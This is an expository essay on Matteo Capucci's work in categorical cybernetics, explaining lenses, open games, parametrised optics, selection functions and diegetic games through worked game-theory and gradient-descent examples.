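# Matteo Capucci on categorical cybernetics and the mathematics of agency

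## Who Matteo Capucci is, and the ideas the work starts from

Matteo Capucci is a mathematician who works in applied category theory, the use of a very general branch of algebra to describe things outside pure mathematics. Capucci studies cybernetic systems, a term Capucci uses on a personal homepage for systems in which a distinguished part controls the rest and receives feedback from it. Examples include a player in a game, a controller that keeps a machine within its limits, and a neural network in training, whose weights change in response to its errors. Capucci hopes that one piece of mathematics can describe how adaptation brings players to an equilibrium, makes a model learn from data, or keeps a controlled system in a viable state. One concrete goal on the homepage is an abstract characterisation of good regulators, along with a modern version of the "internal model principle", roughly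 the idea that a good controller must contain a model of what it controls.

### Career

Capucci started a PhD at the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow on 1 October 2020, according to the *Older news* of the Mathematically Structured Programming (MSP) group, a computer science group that uses category theory and type theory to study computation. University records list a research studentship from that date to 1 October 2024, with Fredrik Nordvall Forsberg as principal investigator and Robert Atkey as co-investigator. Neil Ghani was the supervisor, according to nLab, a wiki that category theorists maintain. Capucci has since become an independent researcher in Safeguarded AI, a programme on mathematical assurance for AI run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

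Capucci does not seem to have completed the PhD yet. According to the homepage in late 2025, Capucci was "in the process of submitting" the thesis, and the nLab entry, revised in March 2026, still listed the PhD as in progress. The MSP group's *Recent MSP publications* page, which includes group news up to 22 October 2026, has a notice of Eigil Rischel's successful defence in November 2025 but none for Capucci, who started on the same day. This is weak evidence, since a news page can miss an event, but nothing newer suggests otherwise. Capucci's homepage also lists game theory under "dormant research", with its foundations almost done, but most of the ideas described here come from games.

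### Where "categorical cybernetics" comes from

The name "categorical cybernetics" predates Capucci's work in the field. *A personal prospect of categorical cybernetics* (Capucci, 2023) credits Jules Hedges with coining it in 2019, after several years of work on a compositional version of game theory. Hedges gives the same account in *What is Categorical Cybernetics?*, a post for the CyberCat Institute, the research institute that Hedges helped to found. The term soon spread. A discussion thread opened by Perrone (2020), *July 7*, announces a conference talk by Toby St. Clere Smithe titled "Cyber Kittens, or First Steps Towards Categorical Cybernetics".

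Hedges defines cybernetics as the control theory of complex systems, and admits that the word has meant more or less whatever each writer wanted. Hedges says the original movement went through a hype cycle in the 1960s and 70s, claimed too much and collapsed. The case for reviving it rests on the mathematical observation that several processes, which different fields study separately, all have a part in which information seems to flow backwards. The best known is backpropagation, which trains a neural network by passing errors back through its layers. Hedges adds value iteration (a way of computing good long-run decisions), Bayesian inference, filtering, and the process at work in compositional game theory. In the slides *From categorical systems theory to categorical cybernetics*, Capucci (2022) similarly defines cybernetic systems as systems with control mechanisms and interactive feedback,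 and names control theory, game theory and learning theory as examples.

These people met in Glasgow. Bruno Gavranović, who was working on categorical machine learning, joined the MSP group in October 2019. Hedges came in September 2020, when Ghani was giving newcomers weekly tutorials on open games, the central objects of Hedges's theory. Capucci and Rischel came a month later. By May 2021, Capucci, Gavranović, Hedges and Rischel had written a joint paper on the foundations of categorical cybernetics.

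Capucci explained the early papers in a series of posts on a personal blog, beginning with *Open cybernetics systems I* (Capucci, 2021). The CyberCat Institute runs a separate blog. Its *Categories* page lists the posts without bylines, and there is no sign that Capucci wrote any of them.

### Categories and lenses

A category consists of objects and arrows between them. When one arrow ends at the object where another begins, the two compose into a single arrow. In a chain of three arrows, the result is the same whichever adjacent pair is composed first. Every object also has an identity arrow, which changes nothing when composed with another arrow. For example, the objects could be three kinds of data: distances in miles, distances in kilometres, and taxi fares. One arrow converts miles to kilometres, and another converts kilometres to a fare. Their composite goes straight from miles to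 the fare, and anyone who knows the two steps can work it out.

A description is compositional if we can compute the whole from its parts and the way they join. Programmers rely on this to build large programs out of functions they understand one by one. Many categories also allow two arrows to run side by side, which is a second way of joining them.

Ordinary functions go one way only. A system with feedback needs a return path, and the simplest arrow that has one is the lens. Capucci, Ghani and colleagues (2021), in *Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency*, define a lens from a pair of sets (X, S) to a pair (Y, R) as two functions:

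- a forward map, get: X → Y
- a backward map, put: X × R → S

Suppose a shop keeps a record of each customer's name and address. The forward map takes a record and returns the address. The backward map takes the old record and a new address, and returns the record with the address replaced. It needs the old record to keep the customer's name. Here X and S are both the set of records, and Y and R are both the set of addresses.

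Lenses compose. An address itself contains a postcode, so there is a second lens that reads and replaces the postcode inside an address. Joined end to end, the two give a lens from customer records to postcodes. Reading is easy: get the address, then get the postcode. Updating takes more steps. Given a record c and a new postcode p, one first runs forward to find the old address, then puts p into that address, then puts the revised address into c:

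put(c, p) = put₁(c, put₂(get₁(c), p))

The forward pass happens first, and the backward pass uses its result. The definition doesn't require S to equal X or R to equal Y, so the same formula applies to much more than databases. For example, the forward pass can send a move in a game and the backward pass can return a payoff.

### Nash equilibrium

Game theory studies decisions whose results depend on what others decide. A strategy profile assigns one strategy to each player. It is a Nash equilibrium if no player can get a higher payoff by changing strategy while everyone else keeps theirs. A profile can still be an equilibrium if a player could switch strategies without changing their own payoff.

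The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below come from *Compositional Game Theory* (Ghani, Hedges and colleagues, 2016), with the first player's payoff written first.

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both players cooperate, either one can raise their payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. If only one defects, the other can go from 0 to 1 by defecting too. If both defect, a player who switches to cooperating alone drops from 1 to 0. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, though both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

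This game also shows why a compositional game theory looks unlikely. A single agent who controlled both moves and cared about the joint result would cooperate twice, but two agents who each do the best they can for themselves do not both cooperate. The behaviour of the whole is therefore not just the behaviour of the parts put side by side, and there is no reason to expect a rule that computes the equilibria of big games from those of small ones.

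### What open games achieved

Hedges found a way round the problem, and first set it out in a doctoral thesis, Hedges (2016). The paper with Ghani, Viktor Winschel and Philipp Zahn gives the compact version. An open game is a fragment of a game with an interface, so that other fragments can attach to it. In the notation for lenses, an open game from (X, S) to (Y, R) has four components:

- a set Σ of strategy profiles
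- a play function Σ × X → Y, which turns a profile and an observation into a move
- a coplay function Σ × X × R → S, which passes something back to whatever came before
- a best response relation, which gives the best replies to each profile in any given context

For each strategy profile, the two middle functions form a lens. An open game is thus a family of these lenses plus a rule for which profiles are good replies to which.

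Unlike the others, coplay has no counterpart in ordinary game theory. Ghani and colleagues explain it with an example in which you give a friend money for a bottle of champagne. The friend buys the bottle from some shop and hands it to you. From the friend's side, what arrives from the shop belongs to R and what goes on to you belongs to S. They call the second quantity coutility, which one fragment of a game returns so that an earlier fragment can use it as utility.

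The solution to the equilibrium problem is to specify a fragment's equilibria for every possible context, rather than as one fixed list. A context is a pair (x, k), where x records what has already happened and k is a function from moves to payoffs that represents everything still to come.

Two such fragments can then be joined. Suppose game H follows game G, with the players in G using σ and those in H using τ. The players in H are judged using the state that σ produces and the original future. The players in G are judged using a new future, which runs each move they might make forward through H with τ held fixed, finds the final payoff, and passes it back through H's coplay function. This construction is again lens composition. For simultaneous play the rule is simpler, because each side treats the other's current move as part of its context.

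The prisoner's dilemma can be rebuilt in this way from two one-person decisions. Each decision fragment has the strategies "cooperate" and "defect", and its best response is whichever maximises the payoff function it receives. Placed side by side, the two fragments receive their payoffs from the table above. If the second player cooperates, the first fragment's payoff is 2 for cooperating and 3 for defecting. If the second player defects, the payoffs are 0 and 1. The first fragment's best response is to defect in both cases, and the same is true of the second fragment. Mutual defection is therefore the best response to every profile, including itself, which makes it the only Nash equilibrium.

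Ghani and colleagues prove that, for simultaneous games in general, the composite has the same pure-strategy equilibria as the textbook game and the same best responses away from equilibrium. They prove a matching result for a class of finite sequential games in which each player sees every earlier move. A game can also combine simultaneous and sequential moves. In one of their examples, a tyre monopolist sets a price, and two rival car makers see it and then simultaneously decide how much to produce.

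The drawback is that each fragment has to include a response to every possible context rather than a short list of solutions. According to the paper, calculating anything beyond a trivial open game by hand is cumbersome and error-prone, so it describes a prototype in the programming language Haskell that does the calculations. The paper also leaves out much of ordinary game theory. Strategies are pure, meaning players cannot randomise, so matching pennies (a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ) has no equilibrium. The paper leaves infinitely repeated games and games where players do not know each other's payoffs to later work.

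### The missing players

A more basic omission is that none of the four components identifies the players. The set Σ holds strategy profiles, but it need not record which part of a profile belongs to which player, or whether the same player makes two decisions in different places. Ghani and colleagues avoid this question in their theorem because its sequential games have a different player at every stage. They thought this restriction could be relaxed with extra work.

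An odd result in their own paper shows that the definition of an open game leaves out the players. To get a category, they treat two open games as equal when their strategies and best responses match up. Under that rule, the prisoner's dilemma equals a game in which one person picks a number from 1 to 4 and wants the highest, because each has four profiles, one of which is always the best reply. They call this a technical consequence of the rule and say that a richer kind of category avoids it. That is fair, but even then the definition doesn't identify the players.

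Whether a set of choices is an equilibrium depends on which player controls which decisions. Capucci and colleagues give a game in which three players make one decision each, and the first and third players always receive the same payoff. Everyone choosing left is an equilibrium. In a companion game, a single player makes both the first and third decisions. Everyone choosing left is no longer an equilibrium, because that player can do better by switching both choices to right. The first and third players in the original game had the same interests, but each could change only their own choice.

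The same paper lists the lack of an explicit player as a weakness of open games that hinders attempts to relate them to the rest of game theory. *Towards foundations of categorical cybernetics* (Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by separating the player from the game. It adds a port to the two-way process, through which a controller sends in a choice and gets feedback out.

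## Agents as controllers of a two-way process

In slides for a 2021 conference, Capucci and colleagues said they wanted *Towards foundations of categorical cybernetics* to describe processes that depend on an outside parameter and send responses back to both the environment and whoever controls the parameter. Open games have no explicit channel for responses to the controller, which the paper adds by combining two existing constructions, Para and optics.

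### Para: parameters that someone else sets

Consider again the arrow that turns kilometres into taxi fares. It needs a distance and a price per kilometre, and these come from different people: the passenger decides how far to go, and the taxi company sets the price. The Para construction keeps the two apart. It takes a category and makes a new one with the same objects, in which an arrow from X to Y consists of a parameter M and an ordinary arrow

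M • X → Y

The dot combines the parameter with the input. Here X holds distances, Y holds fares and M holds prices.

Suppose the passenger then adds a percentage tip, which is the parameter of a second arrow, from fares to totals. At £2 per kilometre, a 10 km trip costs £20, or £22 with a 10% tip. The fare is internal to the composite of the two arrows, since the first produces it and the second uses it, but somebody still has to choose the price and the tip. In general, if the arrow X → Y has parameter M and the arrow Y → Z has parameter N, the composite needs both, written N ⊙ M. Parameters therefore accumulate, so a neural network with fifty layers has fifty sets of weights to fill in, and the composite specifies which set goes to which layer.

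Capucci and Myers (2024), in *Contextful Arrows via Wreath Products*, make the same distinction for machine learning, where a training method sets the parameters and a user supplies the input. They trace this way of composing to a 2012 paper by Hermida and Tennent. Most applied category theorists noticed it only later, when Fong, Spivak and Tuyéras used it to describe backpropagation.

### What it means to act on a process

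In the taxi example, the dot just puts a price and a distance into a pair. The general construction allows the parameters to come from a different category from the inputs, so it needs rules for combining them. The model is the way numbers scale vectors. Scaling by 3 and then by 2 is the same as scaling by 6, and scaling by 1 changes nothing. An actegory is a category on which another category acts by the same two rules:

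- N • (M • X) ≅ (N ⊙ M) • X
- J • X ≅ X, where J is the trivial parameter

The sign ≅ means that a reversible translation connects the two sides, which need not be identical. A tip paired with (price, distance) is a different object from (tip, price) paired with a distance, but both hold the same information. Composing two arrows in Para always uses the first rule to gather their parameters in one place.

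*Actegories for the Working Amthematician* (Capucci and Gavranović, 2022; the spelling is theirs) gives the general theory of actegories. The idea goes back to Jean Bénabou in 1967 and the name to a seminar in Australia at the end of the twentieth century, but there was no comprehensive reference before this paper. Capucci and Gavranović say they became interested because actegories capture the idea of "agency" in categories of systems. The 2021 paper includes a pun on this, that agents act through actions. The pun reflects the idea that an agent and the system it controls can be different kinds of thing, as long as there is a lawful way to apply one to the other.

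Capucci and Gavranović also replaced a technical assumption. Two players who move at the same time need their parameters side by side, and to allow this the 2021 paper assumed that M ⊙ N and N ⊙ M are exactly equal. The paper acknowledged that this is rare, and even ordinary pairs don't satisfy this condition. Capucci and Gavranović instead used a translation between two ways of acting on a pair of systems: with both parameters on the pair at once, or with one parameter on each system. *Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics* (Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto, 2024) still described the full structure expected of Para in the 2021 paper as unproven. In the same year, Capucci and Myers proved a version of it for double categories, which have two kinds of arrow.

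### Adding the return path

Para on its own has no feedback. For that, Capucci and colleagues use optics, a generalisation of the lenses described earlier. An optic has a forward part and a backward part, joined by a memory M:

- forward: X → M • Y
- backward: M • R → S

The forward part produces an output and stores something in M. The backward part combines the contents of M with the response R from the environment. In the shop example, the forward part could store the customer's whole record, and the backward part could discard the old address before adding the new one. Or the forward part could discard the address and store only the name. Nobody outside can tell these apart, so the definition counts them as the same optic. A lens is the special case in which the process can always keep a copy of its input. Optics also allow the two directions to be in different categories, so the forward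 part can be random while the backward part works with averages.

The central step is to apply Para to optics. The parameter is now a pair (P, P′), with P for choices going in and P′ for feedback coming out. For ordinary sets and functions, the result amounts to three functions:

- play: P × X → Y
- coplay: P × X × R → S
- feedback to the controller: P × X × R → P′

Play and coplay come from open games, but the strategies are written P instead of Σ. The feedback function is new. The slides give four examples of what can go through the new port. Variational inference is a method of approximate statistical reasoning, and reinforcement learning is learning from rewards by trial and error.

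| Application | Choice going in | Feedback to the controller | Response from the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Parameters | Gradient on the parameters | Gradient on the output |
| Games | Strategies | Individual payoffs | Payoffs for the output |
| Variational inference | Parameters | Errors | Observation of the output |
| Reinforcement learning | Policies | Value of the policy | Value of the output |

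### Plugging in an agent: a learner with numbers

The port still needs something to control it. Reparametrisation attaches a controller by putting a new map in front of the parameter. For example, a taxi company that sets its prices per mile can use a fare calculator that takes prices per kilometre if it converts them first. With optics, the new map is two-way, so it can change both the choice on its way in and the feedback on its way out. The process underneath, called the arena, stays the same.

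Gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, is one such map. Going forward, it passes the parameter p through unchanged. Going backward, it takes p and its gradient (how fast the error grows as p increases) and returns

p − α × gradient

where α is the step size.

Take a learner that predicts p·x, with x = 2, p = 1, a target of 6 and a step size of 0.1. The loss is half the squared error.

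1. The forward pass gives a prediction of 1 × 2 = 2 and stores p and x.
2. The error is 2 − 6 = −4, so the loss is 8. The gradient on the output is −4.
3. The backward pass multiplies −4 by the stored x to get the gradient on the parameter, −8. It multiplies −4 by the stored p to get the gradient on the input, −4.
4. Gradient descent returns 1 − 0.1 × (−8) = 1.8.

With p = 1.8 the prediction rises to 3.6 and the loss falls to 2.88. The gradient on the input matters when another learner comes before this one. Suppose the input 2 came from an earlier learner that computes q·z, with q = 2 and z = 1. That learner receives −4 as the gradient on its output, and its q becomes 2.4. Composition delivers the right gradient to each learner, so neither learner's update rule has to refer to how the other works.

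The value 1.8 comes out of the controller's port, but parametrised optics do not feed it back in for another round. Capucci and colleagues acknowledge that the structure lacks this feedback mechanism, which is awkward for a theory of cybernetics, and deal with learners and games separately. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto later gave a general account of repetition, using a starting state and a rule that turns each round's response into the next round's input.

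Different agents can use the same signal in different ways. In a generative adversarial network, a generator makes fake samples and a discriminator gives each sample a cost, which should be low for realistic ones. The generator uses gradient descent to lower the cost of its fakes, while the discriminator uses gradient ascent to raise it.

The discriminator appears twice in this network, once for fake samples and once for real ones, and must use the same weights both times, which engineers call weight tying. Capucci and colleagues get this by reparametrising with a copying map, which sends one parameter to both places and adds up the gradients that come back. For example, suppose our learner with p = 1 also has to predict 3 from x = 1, where the gradient is −2. Two separate learners would move to 1.8 and 1.2, but a single learner adds the gradients to get −10 and moves to 2 in both places.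 In a game, the same map can express that one player makes two decisions.

### Goals, and the prisoner's dilemma again

Game theory needs a different kind of agent. A learner improves its parameter a little at a time, but the players in a textbook game compare every option they could have chosen and pick the best at once. Capucci and colleagues describe such a player by a selection function, which takes the value of every option and returns the acceptable ones. If k gives the value of each option, the maximising player accepts x exactly when k(x) ≥ k(x′) for every alternative x′. Other goals are possible, such as accepting anything worth at least 3. (The authors call their version a selection relation, because it can accept several options or none.)

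The Nash product combines two selection functions, ε and δ, into one for pairs of choices. It accepts (x, y) when

- ε accepts x, with the other player's choice fixed at y
- δ accepts y, with the other player's choice fixed at x

This is the usual definition of a Nash equilibrium, except that the players can have any goals. The product covers only independent choices, on the assumption that the players do not communicate.

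Capucci and colleagues test this on the prisoner's dilemma. Their payoffs are larger than those in the earlier table, but the dilemma is the same.

| | Second cooperates (C) | Second defects (D) |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates (C) | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First defects (D) | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The arena takes two moves and returns two payoffs. We first attach two separate maximisers to it. As before, at every pair of moves except (D,D), at least one player gains by switching to defection, so the solution set is {(D,D)}.

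Now attach a single agent who makes both choices and maximises the sum of the payoffs. The reparametrising map passes the pair of moves down and adds up the two payoffs on the way back. The totals are 6 for (C,C), 5 for each mixed pair and 2 for (D,D), so the solution set is {(C,C)}. The arena is the same in both cases, and only the agents above it have changed. (A single agent won't always cooperate twice. If a lone defector got 7 instead of 5, the mixed pairs would have the highest total.)

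Every game built this way determines an open game, but not the other way round, because open games leave out the agents. The paper presents its version as an improvement for this reason. However, the construction is less uniform than the diagrams suggest. They show selection functions as if they were components of the same kind as the arena, but the paper acknowledges in a footnote that this part of the picture is informal.

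### Is agency in the system or in the model?

In another footnote, Capucci and colleagues remark that agency is a property of the model of a system, not of the system itself. They support this by noting that every arrow in the Para construction is already an arrow of the original category, arranged differently.

In the learner, for example, nothing about the multiplication p·x makes p the parameter. We could keep the same multiplication but fix p = 1 and let an agent adjust x instead, as someone might adjust an image until a trained network gives the answer they want. The gradient on x is −4, so x would go from 2 to 2.4.

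This freedom lets an economist model a firm as one player, then as several departments with their own goals, without rebuilding the model of the market around it. A modeller can also analyse what a thermostat does without first settling whether it is really an agent.

The framework is much less help to someone who wants to find agents in the world. Suppose we watch two machines play the prisoner's dilemma and both always cooperate. The framework can describe them as a single agent that maximises the total, as two agents that each care about the total, or as two fixed devices with no goals. All three predict mutual cooperation, and the 2021 paper gives no way to choose among them.

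An experiment could narrow this down. If we changed the payoffs, the fixed devices would behave the same, but the maximisers might not. To tell one agent from two, we could use a game with a good outcome and a better one, where reaching the better one requires changing both moves. Two agents could get stuck at the less good one, but a single maximiser could not. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use this kind of test to define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. They then derive an algorithm that searches empirical data for agents, which Capucci and colleagues do not offer.

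A test like this may still depend on the modeller's choices. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that attributing agency always depends on a reference frame, a set of arbitrary commitments such as where to draw the boundary around the system. It leaves a precise mathematical account of these frames to later research. Choosing which variables count as parameters looks like one part of such an account, although the 2021 paper does not present it that way.

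*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) takes the opposing view. It objects that if agency depends on the observer's frame, it is a property of a perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. It proposes ranking systems into three classes by how they process information and looking for agency only in the highest class.

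I think this objection goes too far, and a later paper that Capucci co-wrote helps to show why. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) also hold that an observer attributes goals and beliefs to a system, but they add that the patterns which make this possible are real properties of the system. An observer may decide that a room should stay between 19°C and 25°C, but whether the thermostat keeps it there is a matter of fact. Similarly, anyone may call p the learner's parameter, but the claim that gradient descent controls it implies a value of 1.8 after one step, which may turn out to be wrong. So an observer can choose any model, but whether it succeeds depends on the system. The question of which of several successful models to prefer remains open.

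### Later uses

The most detailed later application is the 2024 paper on reinforcement learning. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto fit several standard algorithms into the framework, including SARSA, Q-learning and actor-critic methods. SARSA keeps a table Q of how good each action is in each state. After the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and takes action a′ in the next state s′, the algorithm moves Q(s,a) towards the target

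r + γQ(s′,a′)

where γ is a discount on future rewards. If r = 1, γ = 0.9 and Q(s′,a′) = 10, the target is 10. With a learning rate of 0.1, an old value of 8 becomes 8.2.

Parametrised optics appear here at two levels. A smaller optic calculates the target, with the agent's latest experience as its parameter. That calculation becomes the backward part of a larger optic, whose forward part turns the table into a policy for the agent. The diagrams also show a known difference between SARSA and Q-learning. In SARSA, one policy controls two copies of the agent, much like weight tying, whereas Q-learning uses a separate internal policy to calculate its target.

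Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto see this coverage as strong evidence that the approach is natural. It is decent evidence that the framework is flexible, but the algorithms already existed, and the paper does not use the framework to make any of them learn better. The step that improves a policy by picking the best action in every state also fits badly, because it does not come from an optic in the way that the step for improving values does. For simplicity, the paper leaves out cases where the available actions depend on the state.

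*Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), a working paper on comparing designs for AI with general abilities, cites both the 2021 paper and the one on reinforcement learning. Spivak (2026) uses the ideas more substantially in *Compositional Dynamics in Learning and Mechanics*, which applies the Para construction from the 2021 paper to lenses and adds a potential, a quantity that drives the system. The potential is the loss in learning and potential energy in mechanics. For a neural network, the construction gives gradient descent with backpropagation. For particles joined by springs, it gives a discrete wave equation if the system stores both position and momentum, and a discrete heat equation if it stores only position. Spivak names a 2024 paper with Capucci and Owen Lynch as the closest predecessor.

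The construction covers a wide range of systems, which makes agents harder to detect. A chain of springs has an adjustable parameter and a feedback signal, just as a learner does, but few people would call it an agent. Having a controller's port with feedback is therefore not enough to identify a system as an agent.

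## How players, goals and feedback enter a game

In the prisoner's dilemma, neither player has anything to observe before moving. Other games have an order of play and some hidden information, and economists commonly draw them as trees, known as extensive-form games. In *Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency*, Capucci and colleagues give a procedure that turns any finite such tree into an arena with players attached. To do this, they had to extend open games with a record of which player owns which decisions and with operations for choosing between games.

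### Trees and information sets

Each branching point of a tree, or node, belongs to a player, who picks one of the branches. Each leaf lists the payoffs. A strategy fixes a move at every node the player owns, even those the player's own earlier moves rule out, because testing for an equilibrium requires knowing what would have happened if a player had moved differently.

The three-player game and its companion, described earlier, are both such trees. In the three-player tree, player 1 moves first. Player 2 moves next if player 1 chose left (L), and player 3 if player 1 chose right (R).

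| Player 1 | Next move | Payoffs to players 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| L | Player 2 chooses L | 1, 3, 1 |
| L | Player 2 chooses R | 4, 0, 4 |
| R | Player 3 chooses L | 0, 0, 0 |
| R | Player 3 chooses R | 8, 5, 8 |

Suppose everyone plans to choose L. If player 1 alone switches, player 1's payoff falls from 1 to 0. If player 2 alone switches, player 2's falls from 3 to 0. Play never reaches player 3, so player 3's switching changes nothing. So (L,L,L) is an equilibrium, although players 1 and 3 would both much prefer a payoff of 8.

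In the companion tree, where player 1 also makes player 3's decision, switching both moves to R raises player 1's payoff from 1 to 8. In *Games with players*, a talk to the MSP group, Capucci (2021) says that open games used to test only "one-shot deviations", meaning changes at a single decision. That test would wrongly accept the all-left profile in this tree, because neither switch helps on its own.

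Trees represent hidden information with information sets, which are groups of nodes that a player cannot tell apart. The player therefore has to make the same move at every node in the set. In another of the paper's examples, player 1 chooses L or R, and then player 2 chooses l or r.

| | Player 2 chooses l | Player 2 chooses r |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses L | 1, 4 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses R | 5, 2 | 0, 2 |

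If player 2 can see player 1's move, there is an equilibrium in which player 1 plays L and gets 1, while player 2 gets 4. Player 2 plans to answer L with l and R with r, so player 1 would get 0 by switching to R. If both of player 2's nodes are in one information set, player 2 must plan the same answer to both moves. When that answer is l, player 1 does better with R, and (R,l) is an equilibrium in which player 1 gets 5 and player 2 gets 2. Capucci and colleagues call it the only equilibrium, which is a small slip, because (R,r) also meets their definition that neither player gains by switching alone.

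### Translating a tree

The translation produces open games with agency. Each consists of an arena and a selection function on its strategies. To find the equilibria, a modeller supplies a starting state and a payoff function, which together turn the arena into a function from strategy profiles to rewards. The selection function then picks out the acceptable profiles. If the game has named players, each has their own strategy set and selection function, and the Nash product combines the selection functions.

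The new choice operators work on arenas. Under external choice, the environment decides which of several arenas the players enter, so players need a strategy ready for each. Under internal choice, the players decide, and a strategy covers only the arena they pick. If one arena has 2 strategies and another has 3, external choice gives 2 × 3 = 6 strategies and internal choice gives 2 + 3 = 5. Internal choice doesn't specify which player decides, so the modeller has to add a rule. Capucci and colleagues suggest a majority vote, with a default arena for when there is no majority.

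The translation turns each node into a one-player decision, followed by an external choice among the arenas for its branches. The move determines which arena comes next, and players further down the tree have a plan for each possible arena. Payoffs travel back along the same route. The procedure then groups the decisions by player, wherever they are in the tree. For an information set, it uses a copying map to apply one choice at every node in the set, much like weight tying in a neural network. Finally, it gives each player a maximising selection function.

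Capucci and colleagues prove that the resulting game has the same Nash equilibria as the tree. Hedges's thesis had already proved this for games of perfect information, where players see every earlier move, but the result for imperfect information was new.

The paper also identifies a weakness in selection functions, which are "not compositional". Sequential and parallel composition can be extended from arenas to whole games, but there is no standard way to extend reparametrisation or either kind of choice. The pair of trees shows the difficulty. If players 1 and 3 each maximise separately, the Nash product of their selection functions accepts the all-left profile, but a single maximiser who makes both decisions rejects it. The merged player's selection function is therefore not the product of the original two and has to be specified separately.

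Capucci and colleagues deal with this by building the whole arena first and adding the preferences last. That works, but it makes only the arena compositional, not the players' goals. In the slides for the paper, they call agency "non-local" because one player's decisions can be far apart in a game and the usual ways of joining arenas do not connect them. CyberCat Institute's *Colimits of Selection Functions* (2024) later described a better-behaved category of selection functions, with more ways of gluing them together.

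### Games with no agents in them

Capucci (2023), in *Diegetic Representation of Feedback in Open Games*, criticises this earlier work more sharply, saying that open games with agency "have no agents". In the 2021 foundations paper, an agent is a two-way map attached to the controller's port. Gradient descent fits this definition, but a selection function doesn't, because the modeller applies it from outside after closing the game. Capucci credits Gavranović with insisting on this flaw.

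The word "diegetic" comes from the study of narrative, where it describes what belongs to the world of the story. Dialogue is diegetic, but a film's soundtrack usually is not. In the 2021 games, players' moves and payoffs are inside the game, but the comparison of alternatives that determines whether a profile is an equilibrium happens outside it. Capucci also complains that coplay has no clear role. In practice it often copies payoffs or discards them, so it is hard to see why a game needs a backward pass.

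Capucci first fixes the feedback that players receive. A player who cooperates and receives only the number 3 cannot tell whether defecting would have given a higher payoff. Capucci therefore replaces the number with a payoff function, which gives the payoff of every alternative.

The backward map then follows from the forward one. Suppose a stage of the game turns x into f(x), and u gives the payoff of every outcome of that stage. The payoff function for the stage before is

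x ↦ u(f(x))

To value an alternative x, one applies the play function to it and looks up the value of the result. In this version the modeller specifies only the play function, which determines coplay.

One more map is needed when several people choose. Capucci calls it the Nashator. It takes the current choices x̄ and ȳ and a payoff function u on pairs, and returns two functions:

n(x̄, ȳ, u) = (u(−, ȳ), u(x̄, −))

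The dash marks the choice that varies. Each player receives a payoff function of their own choice, with everyone else's choices fixed at their current values.

Finally, a selection lens turns this feedback into a response. Its forward part passes the player's strategy into the arena. Its backward part is the selection function, which takes the payoff function and returns the set of strategies the player would accept. The lens is attached to the controller's port, where the 2021 definition puts an agent.

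In the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. With these payoffs, the players receive the following functions.

| Current moves | Player 1 receives | Player 2 receives | Moves they select |
|---|---|---|---|
| (C,C) | C ↦ 3, D ↦ 5 | C ↦ 3, D ↦ 5 | (D,D) |
| (C,D) | C ↦ 0, D ↦ 1 | C ↦ 3, D ↦ 5 | (D,D) |
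| (D,C) | C ↦ 3, D ↦ 5 | C ↦ 0, D ↦ 1 | (D,D) |
| (D,D) | C ↦ 0, D ↦ 1 | C ↦ 0, D ↦ 1 | (D,D) |

At (C,C) both players switch to D. At (D,D) neither switches, so (D,D) is a fixed point, a profile that is among the responses to itself.

Capucci proves that, for any game in which a finite number of players choose once and simultaneously, a profile is a Nash equilibrium exactly when it is a fixed point of the corresponding diegetic game. The proof follows a profile around the closed system. The arena sends back the full payoff function, the Nashator gives each player a slice of it, and each selection lens returns that player's best choices. Together, these are the best responses to the original profile, and a Nash equilibrium is by definition a best response to itself. The proof takes only a few lines because the construction already supplies these steps. The theorem is best read as a check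 that moving the players' reasoning inside the game has not changed which profiles are equilibria.

Capucci prefers a variant in which the payoff function returns each option's payoff minus the current payoff, a difference game theorists call regret. Player 1 would receive C ↦ 0 and D ↦ 2 at (C,C), and C ↦ −1 and D ↦ 0 at (D,D). Subtracting the same number from every payoff doesn't affect a maximiser's choice, but it makes the feedback look more like a derivative.

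### Why coalitions break more easily than they form

A modeller can also leave out the Nashator. Converting two players' combined play function in one step gives a single payoff function on pairs of moves, and the two can compare joint changes as a coalition would. If the modeller instead converts the play functions separately and then joins them, each player sees only unilateral changes. Applying the Nashator to the coalition splits it into the two separate players.

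There is no standard way to recover the game's full payoffs from the functions that individual players receive. At (D,D) in the prisoner's dilemma, each player receives the function C ↦ 0, D ↦ 1. The payoff of 3 for mutual cooperation is in neither function and cannot be worked out from the two together. Another reason, according to Capucci, is that the members of a coalition must agree on how to share what they earn. The mathematics does not determine which agreement they reach.

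The same idea explains the pair of trees. Fix player 2's move at L. When separate players make the other two decisions, player 1 receives L ↦ 1, R ↦ 0 and player 3 receives L ↦ 1, R ↦ 1, so neither has a reason to leave L. When one player makes both decisions, the feedback covers pairs:

(L,L) ↦ 1, (L,R) ↦ 1, (R,L) ↦ 0, (R,R) ↦ 8

The 8 appears only in the joint function, so a modeller cannot build such a game by converting each stage separately, since that would split player 1 in two. For a player who moves twice, Capucci converts the whole play function at once, then applies the Nashator to separate that player from the others. The diegetic version puts agents inside the game, but the modeller still needs to know which player makes which decisions before converting anything.

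### The comparison with backpropagation

Capucci's new games closely resemble neural networks in training.

| Games | Learners |
|---|---|
| Strategies | Parameters |
| Payoff function over the alternatives | Gradient of the loss |
| Running alternatives forward to value them | Backpropagating the gradient |
| Deviations | Directions of change |
| Selection function | Rule that turns a gradient into a direction |

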